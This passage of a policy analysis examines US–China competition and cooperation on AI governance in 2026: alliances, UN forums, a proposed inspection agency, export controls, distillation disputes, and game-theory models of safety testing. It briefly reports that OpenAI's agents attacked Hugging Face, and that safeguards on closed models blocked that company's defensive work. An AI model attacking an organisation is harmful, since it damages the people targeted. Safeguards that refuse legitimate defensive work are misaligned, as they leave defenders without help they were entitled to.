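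Trump objects to rules with global reach, but his administration had just proposed an incident channel to China and has signed several AI agreements with partners. One of these, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. The European Commission signed for the EU in June.

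Jacob Helberg, the US official who designed Pax Silica, calls it a "coalition of capabilities". In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) argues against what he describes as the UN's idea that every country should have its own computers, data and models. He reasons that if forty governments each build a national AI champion, they will spend billions copying last year's technology in markets too small to support it. He points out that the United States had no company making the core equipment for 5G phone networks, so it bought that equipment from allies and concentrated on the software that runs over the networks.

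The economics make sense as long as the supplier keeps supplying. In June 2026, the month Helberg's essay appeared, the US government held back foreign access to Claude Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, many US partners have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that he expected much of the world to lean toward Chinese open models as a result (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

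Neither Pax Silica nor the related *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, signed by 35 countries, is a plan for governing dangerous AI. The joint statement, posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation", investment and trusted supply chains. It contains nothing on AI incidents, human control or tests for dangerous abilities. A small country looking for guidance on testing a frontier model would find little in it, and not much more in what WAICO has published so far.

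The State Department has nevertheless drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It does not name China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. China's embassy replied that politicising technology would only hold AI back. The department had not sent the letter when The Next Web wrote about it late in the summer.

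Kazakhstan, then the only country known to have joined both groups, shows how difficult the threat would be to carry out. Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals so that it can rely less on China, and expelling the country would push it toward China.

### The record at the United Nations

The two governments have cooperated better at the UN than their current positions suggest. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, and both resolutions were adopted without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was on helping developing countries build AI capacity and had more than 140.

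Each government easily accepted the other's preferred language, partly because neither resolution is binding and both leave out military AI. The emphasis differed, as the American text urged countries not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, while the Chinese text called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing can use against US technology restrictions.

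In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its first report described the evidence but made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs feared these would politicise the panel. All 193 member states met for the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

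More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This division has little to do with the one between the US and China, but China's offer of training and open models fits what most governments say they want.

The dialogue may not last long enough to write rules. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought the UN could most plausibly serve as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions. Participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems.

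### What the Security Council heard

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can issue orders that every UN member must obey, but the United States and China each have a veto. On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in the United States, the Council heard from scientists, companies and governments. The requests in the table come from Roytburg's account, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for licensing, Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

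| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | First, narrow agreements that every country can support; then ways for states to verify one another's commitments; then a global alert system |
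| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Open models, so that a few companies and countries do not control AI |
| Pakistan's foreign minister | Human judgment and control; safety measures that do not deny countries technology |

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all wanted a way to report incidents. This is probably the easiest of their requests to meet, because it restricts no one's research and a government can join without giving up a model.

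Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so the ban would add little to most states' existing obligations. It could be more useful if it required governments to stop private developers from releasing models that help people make these weapons. The convention has no inspectors, and governments have argued for decades about adding them, so Amodei's second step would be much harder than the first.

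Delangue spoke from experience. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's defensive work, so they turned to an open Chinese model. The case is good evidence that safeguards can stop defenders as well as attackers, but weaker evidence that open models make everyone safer. Attackers can download open models too, and closed developers could fix the problem by giving verified defenders special access. All three executives also had commercial interests in their answers. Hugging Face hosts open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones and, as Roytburg observed, can afford extensive testing more easily than smaller rivals.

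At a UN Security Council meeting on AI, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). As long as Washington seems certain to veto a binding measure, China can support shared governance without finding out what it would have to give up.

China might have to give up a good deal to accept global AI rules. In July 2026 Beijing sent a UN meeting on cyber security a position paper holding that all countries may "independently choose" how they develop digital technology. A verification system would limit that choice, because foreign inspectors might have to enter Chinese data centres. Xi, Bengio and Pakistan's minister all use the phrase "human control", but they agree less than this suggests. Chatham House argues that in China the phrase effectively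 means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

Some Chinese commentators distrust American motives. The columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times that Washington was using its talks with Beijing to push through global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech at the UN, in which he rejected global rules altogether. The complaint would fit American export restrictions better.

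### An atomic energy agency for AI

The most ambitious proposal for a global body is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Guterres backed the idea in June 2023, a month before the Security Council first met on AI. R. David Edelman heard it in the corridors of a UN conference in Geneva in 2026. In the Brookings podcast with Ryan Hass, he granted that it has "great clarity". He thought it appealed especially to countries that lack the resources to govern AI by themselves.

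The IAEA works through agreements with states. A government declares its nuclear material, inspectors count and measure it, and the agency's board can report a country that cheats to the Security Council. The agency also helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. An AI agency could in principle apply the same checks to large data centres and frontier models, and could help poorer countries test the systems they buy.

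Edelman's first objection is that if national governments have trouble keeping up with AI, international organisations may have more. The history of the IAEA supports him. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, about 43 months later. According to the UN panel, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for 43 months, the tasks would grow between 70-fold (2^(43/7)) and 1,700-fold (2^(43/4)) before a similar AI agency opened. The agency's founders could leave the technical rules to its staff, who could revise them every few months, but governments would still have to agree to set it up.

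His second objection is that AI is privately owned, so governments have no monopoly to place under inspection. An intergovernmental body also usually excludes companies and civil society. Private ownership is a less serious obstacle than it looks, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants in many countries. Each government accepts the inspections and requires its companies to admit the inspectors, and it could do the same with AI companies. Copying is a harder problem. Inspectors can check a stock of uranium by weighing it, but anyone with access to a model can copy it in minutes and leave the original in place.

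Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is fairness. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons. Those five choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, while the other members must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries without frontier models most closely and do little to inspect the two leaders in AI.

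Poorer states fear something close to this. Pakistan's minister warned the Security Council against letting safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is especially wary because it never joined the 1968 treaty and has long faced restrictions on buying nuclear technology, but the worry extends beyond Pakistan. If a licence required $5 million of testing for each new model, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on testing one model, while a start-up in Nairobi with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

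A high threshold would remove most of that burden, because very few developers in poorer countries train models near the frontier. It would not settle the argument over open models. If the agency decided that the most capable ones were too dangerous to publish, the start-up in Nairobi would lose a free model it builds on and have to buy access from an American or Chinese company that could cut it off. Guterres has called for "locked-in" access for developing countries. An agency that could guarantee such access, as well as restrict it, would give these countries a reason to accept its inspectors, but the United States and China would have to promise to provide the access.

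## Why rivalry makes agreement hard, and where the proposals differ

Every plan for governing AI that includes the United States and China, from a list of emergency contacts to a global inspectorate, needs the consent of two governments that treat each other as their main competitor. Some of the obstacles to agreement would exist between any two rivals, while others come from decisions that Washington and Beijing made in 2025 and 2026.

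### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. States have no higher authority to protect them and cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so a cautious government prepares for the worst. Its rival cannot be sure the preparations are defensive, so it prepares as well. Both may end up less secure than they began, even if neither wanted a conflict.

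Xiao Qian, replying to Sisson in the Brookings–Tsinghua paper of November 2025, argues that competition over AI has many features of such a dilemma, starting with the lack of any authority over the technology. Americans grew wary of China's rise and of programmes such as the Made in China 2025 industrial plan. Washington then tightened export controls, screened investment more strictly and restricted Chinese companies. Beijing took these measures as an attempt to contain China. Xiao also says that alliances excluding China have not made the world safer, and cites two reports that found widespread insecurity. Those reports appeared during wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so they are weak evidence about AI policy.

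Xiao describes American restrictions in much more detail than the Chinese military programmes that Americans might fear. But the mechanism works in both directions. When China responds to chip controls by building its own chip industry, American officials see a rival that will soon be harder to restrain, and some conclude that the controls should be tighter.

Xiao suggests that each country state clearly which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding them. The two sides could exchange safety principles and best practices in the remaining areas. This would make restrictions more predictable without removing them, so it resembles a confidence-building measure. Agencies that keep finding new risks would also have to refrain from expanding the restricted areas in response.

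Herz's idea explains rivalry between states that want to be safe. It fits less well if one of them wants to dominate, because the other's fear is then correct and reassurance would leave it exposed. Both governments have given their rival reasons for suspicion. Xiao notes that the American AI plan speaks of "winning the AI race", and Donald Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Xi Jinping expressed China's ambition to lead in setting global AI standards in a speech in Shanghai, according to *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026).

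Despite these statements, either government might accept safety if it could have it. A government may want to win mainly because it fears what its rival would do after winning. This fear is hard to ease in the case of AI because many people expect that whichever country first builds far more capable systems will gain a lasting advantage. If a country must be first to be safe, two countries that want only safety cannot both have it, and they will behave much like two that want dominance.

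Fear and ambition require different remedies, though. Advance notice of a military exercise can calm a frightened rival but will not change an ambitious rival's plans. Against an ambitious rival, a country needs either limits it can verify or safety measures that benefit the country whatever the rival does.

### Why military AI is hard to inspect

In his part of the same paper, Colin Kahl explains why limits are hard to check. Research on earlier arms control suggests that agreements are especially difficult when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. Kahl says AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". First, the same software can have civilian and military uses, and a tool for attacking computers may be on either kind of network. Second, even among military equipment, a drone or satellite that uses AI looks almost identical to one that does not.

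Suppose two drones look identical, but one fires only when a pilot orders it to and the other can choose its own targets. Photographs would not show an inspector the difference. Reading the software might, but it would also show the inspector how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. The owner could also install different software the day after the inspection.

Kahl thinks transparency can discourage agreement, because the access that would reassure one side exposes weaknesses in the other's systems, or at least makes the other side fear espionage. The problem will get worse as armed forces put AI into nearly everything, because an agreement on "military AI" would then cover most of their equipment.

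Sun Chenghao points out that many missiles, bombers and communication satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and considers it impractical to separate them. Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI against nuclear command systems would therefore be hard to keep in a conventional war, since one satellite might carry both nuclear and conventional orders. Sun would focus on helping officials judge, during a crisis, what an activated system is meant to do.

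Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without seeing everything. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country may check the plane beforehand or supply its own. In a data centre, a device might similarly report how much computing a training run used and nothing about the model. No one has such a device for drones, because the software contains both the secret and what inspectors need to check. Open Skies was carefully designed, but politics still led the United States to leave in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

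### An illustration: test first or release at once

A simple game shows how rivalry can stop two countries from adopting a safety measure that both would like. Each country has a new model and must either test it for longer or release it at once, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in each cell are invented; the first is the benefit to country A and the second is the benefit to country B.

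| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had tested. Better information does not help, because A would release even if it knew that B was testing.

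Now suppose that untested models often cause accidents. The accidents lower the benefit of releasing alone from 4 to 3, and joint testing is worth 4 to each country because it also protects it from the other's accidents.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will test with probability *p*, its expected benefits are

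testing: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

releasing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Testing is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. Two countries that each expect the other to release will still both release, but in this game information can change that outcome. If an exchange of testing methods raised A's estimate of *p* from 40% to 60%, A would switch from releasing to testing without any treaty.

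The proposals for modest exchanges work best in the second game. In the first, the countries need an enforceable limit or some other change to the benefits, which is closer to what supporters of binding rules want. Which game applies probably varies from model to model. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although rivals were free to press ahead, so at least one company judged that it would not benefit from releasing a dangerous model alone.

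An ambition to dominate makes joint testing much harder to achieve in the second game. Suppose a government counts every unit its rival gains as a loss of *w* units to itself. If the rival is testing, the government values joint testing at 4 − 4*w* and releasing alone at 3 − *w*. If *w* is one fifth, the government will test only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival will too. Once *w* passes one third, releasing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this will release too, even if it only wants safety.

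Repetition can make cooperation easier. In the first game, suppose the countries face the same choice with every new model, and each tests until the other cheats, after which both release without testing from then on. If a country gives each round *d* times the weight of the one before, then continuing to test is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), while cheating once is worth 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. But this only works if each country can find out whether the other tested, and skipped tests, unlike releases, are not public.

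The game treats each country as one decision-maker, although competing companies build most of the models. It leaves out third countries that might release first and tests that are done badly. It gives both sides the same benefits, although the leader and the follower may lose different amounts by waiting. No one knows the real numbers, and officials who disagree about the risk of accidents may believe they are playing different games.

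### Export controls

Washington imposed its best-known restrictions before the current talks, barring sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019 and of high-end Nvidia AI chips in October 2022, as Asia Times recounts. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also restricted the rental of chips. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China.

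The rule took effect on the day of the summit. It could matter a lot, because analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026). The effect will depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

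Export controls make safety agreements harder to reach, partly because they make delays more damaging for developers with few chips. These developers already need longer to train a model, so several extra months of testing may set them back more than they would set back a rival with plenty of chips. The controls also give Chinese officials a grievance to raise whenever American officials want to discuss safety. And if American officials believe that controls alone will preserve their country's lead, they have less reason to accept limits on American companies.

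In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) calls the controls "a policy of the past". He argues that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off, and that controls only speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. The case of Nvidia's H200 chip supports the first claim. Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

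But Chinese companies still want the computing power. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). So the controls can slow Chinese developers in the short run while also pushing China toward self-sufficiency in the long run.

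Domestic politics limits what American negotiators could offer. MacCarthy lists several measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, including one that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. These measures gained support in November after a spying allegation involving a businesswoman linked to Nvidia's chief executive. China's foreign ministry called the allegation groundless. If Congress had power over chip exports, a president could not promise to relax the controls without its support.

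Neither government has allowed the dispute to end the wider truce. In June a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American exporters may sell to foreign organisations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's commerce ministry said the November rule broke an understanding between the two presidents, but a few days later it extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium and other minerals, a market in which China has great power. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

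### The dispute over copied models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies object when a rival distills one of theirs. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

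The US government took up the complaint in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day a White House memo accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University interpreted the memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

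The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge of copying as "AI hegemonism", saying that Chinese and American models had come out at nearly the same time and that some Chinese models were ahead in certain abilities. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. In September the ministry again called distillation a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

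Close release dates do not rule out copying, because a developer can learn from a rival's earlier model. There is some evidence that distillation helped at least one Chinese company. A person familiar with Z.AI's work told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay of its next flagship model. This single anonymous account does not show how much of the company's progress came from copying.

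The dispute could obstruct joint work on testing. A team checking a foreign model for dangerous abilities sends it many questions and tries to get past its safeguards. Someone copying the model may do much the same, and a company watching its servers could have trouble telling the two apart. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from modifying their conversation history. Unless the two sides agree on a way to identify honest testers, such defences could hinder them.

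### Product bans and fewer meetings

Each government now treats many of the other's products as security risks. Xiao lists American restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and on network-connected power inverters, as well as the Chinese warning about Claude that led Alibaba to ban it. American regulators also barred imports of Chinese drones. In August 2026 China responded with controls on its drone exports to the United States and a ban on dealings with six American organisations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

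Some of these worries may be justified, since a connected device can carry hidden software. But a government that wants to protect its own industry can use the same argument. Its rival can seldom tell whether the motive is security or protectionism, so the security dilemma arises over ordinary goods as well as weapons.

Researchers have fewer chances to clear up such suspicions. In March the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a handbook that linked to a broad database of organisations under US sanctions, including dozens of Chinese ones. The handbook suggested that none of them could take part, according to The Wire China (2026). The organisers later said they had meant a narrower list. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had stopped accepting applications for travel funding to the conference and said it would not recognise papers accepted there,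 according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

Beijing has also restricted its own experts' travel. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). A year earlier, Beijing had reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared leaks and recruitment by American firms (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). Xiao's proposal for meetings in third countries would avoid American visa problems but not the need for Chinese permission. In terms of the second game, fewer meetings give each country less evidence for judging whether the other will test.

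### A narrowing gap

After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3%. The gap had been about 9% in May, according to China Daily. A country with a small lead risks losing it by being cautious. If a country is nine months ahead, it can spend three months on tests and still be six months ahead, but a country that is two months ahead would end up a month behind.

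Yet a small gap can also help negotiations. A country that is far behind will see any limit as a way to keep it behind, while countries that are nearly equal can accept the same limit without admitting inferiority. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals had become roughly comparable.

It is also unclear how close the two countries are in AI. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, says the United States is well ahead in both hardware and software. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) also cites analysts who think China's AI industry will be short of computing power for only another 24 to 36 months. These views are partly compatible with Bloomberg's figures, because benchmarks measure finished models rather than the capacity to build the next ones. The delays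 at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that the gap could widen again.

This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to wait. An American official who expects the new controls to work can hope for a better bargain in a year, and a Chinese official who expects plenty of domestic chips in three years can hope for a better bargain then.

### Who gains from talking

Harding thinks American officials should be sceptical that guardrails will restrain China if no one can verify or enforce them. He would judge summits by what Beijing does afterwards, and he rejects any arrangement that weakens chip controls in return for calmer relations. In September he pointed to trouble over Chinese promises to buy American aircraft and farm goods. Aircraft purchases are much easier to check than safety tests, and the record on them has since improved a little. In November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to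 buy 50 Boeing jets.

An exchange of testing methods would not restrain either country, so Beijing could not gain by breaking a promise. But even talks without promises can have drawbacks. The administration's decision in June not to blacklist Chinese firms shows that the wish for good relations can delay a restriction, which supports Harding's concern about lost leverage. The November rule is evidence against that concern, since Washington imposed it in the week of a summit.

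Critics in China see the same talks as a tool of containment. The columnist Chen Xia predicted in July that Washington would offer "toothless" clauses on risk and concede nothing on export controls or access to technology. He called Trump's approach a tactic for the November elections and expected containment to become more obvious afterwards. The new chip rule came 13 days after the vote, which fits his prediction, but The Straits Times attributes the pressure for it to critics of China who gained influence from the Republican defeat and the Nvidia scandal. Trump then lobbied for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, a prominent supporter of selling chips to China, which does not suggest a settled plan.

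The suspicion of containment is easiest to understand when the proposal is to slow down, because a pause tends to keep competitors in their current order. Stan reported that Beijing has dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. Chris McGuire would combine safety agreements with tighter export controls to protect the American lead, which is close to what Chinese critics fear. But not every safety measure serves containment. A better test for biological risks, for example, would protect Chinese cities as much as American ones.

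The two groups of critics also want opposite things from the agenda. Keeping chips out of the talks addresses Harding's fear that Washington will trade them away, but to Chen it confirms that Washington will discuss only its own concerns. No agenda can satisfy both, so the governments may do better to settle for topics on which each would gain something even if its critics were right about the other side.

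### How the proposals compare

The experts disagree about how much trust must come first, so their proposals make very different demands for verification. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl's measures and Matt Sheehan's parallel action need little trust, and the draft agreement to halt superintelligence would rely on inspectors instead.

The table compares the main proposals. The entries in the cost column are judgements of how far each measure would slow a country or help its rival. The official positions run to early December 2026 and include the dialogue and incident channel that Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described after the September summit.

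| Proposal | Gap | Verification needed | Cost to either side's lead | Official uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | No shared rule on AI and nuclear use | Hardly possible, but little reason to cheat | Almost none | Both presidents endorsed it in 2024, in matching words |
| Kahl's military measures | Accidents and misread actions between armed forces | Little for notices and definitions; access to software or records for the pledge on firing | Low | No specific measure adopted |
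| Human involvement in all major military decisions | No detailed rule for conventional weapons | Records of what operators knew and decided | Low to high, depending on what "involved" means | Rests on Scott Bessent's account |
| Incident channel | No agreed way to warn of AI accidents | Little at first; evidence after an alert | Low, apart from embarrassment and exposed flaws | Agreed in September 2026; no published rules |
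| Exchange of testing methods | No common way to compare safety tests | None for the exchange itself | Low if each side withholds questions and techniques | Bessent expected it; no published account of an exchange |
| Cooperation against misuse | Criminals and terrorists with powerful models | Little for sharing warnings; proof of responsibility for "negative lists" | Low, but high for China if it restricts open models | Bessent announced a protocol in May 2026; no published text |
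| Red lines for AI systems | No limits on dangerous abilities or behaviour | Test results, developers' records and outside audits | Moderate to high, if models must wait or shut down | None |
| Halt to superintelligence | No limit on the most advanced training | Constant monitoring of chips, data centres and research | Very high; it would erase the American lead and stop China from gaining one | None |
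| Global agency with inspectors | No common forum or worldwide checks | Inspections in many countries | High for the two leaders if it covers them fully | Washington rejects global controls; Beijing supports global governance but has accepted no inspections |
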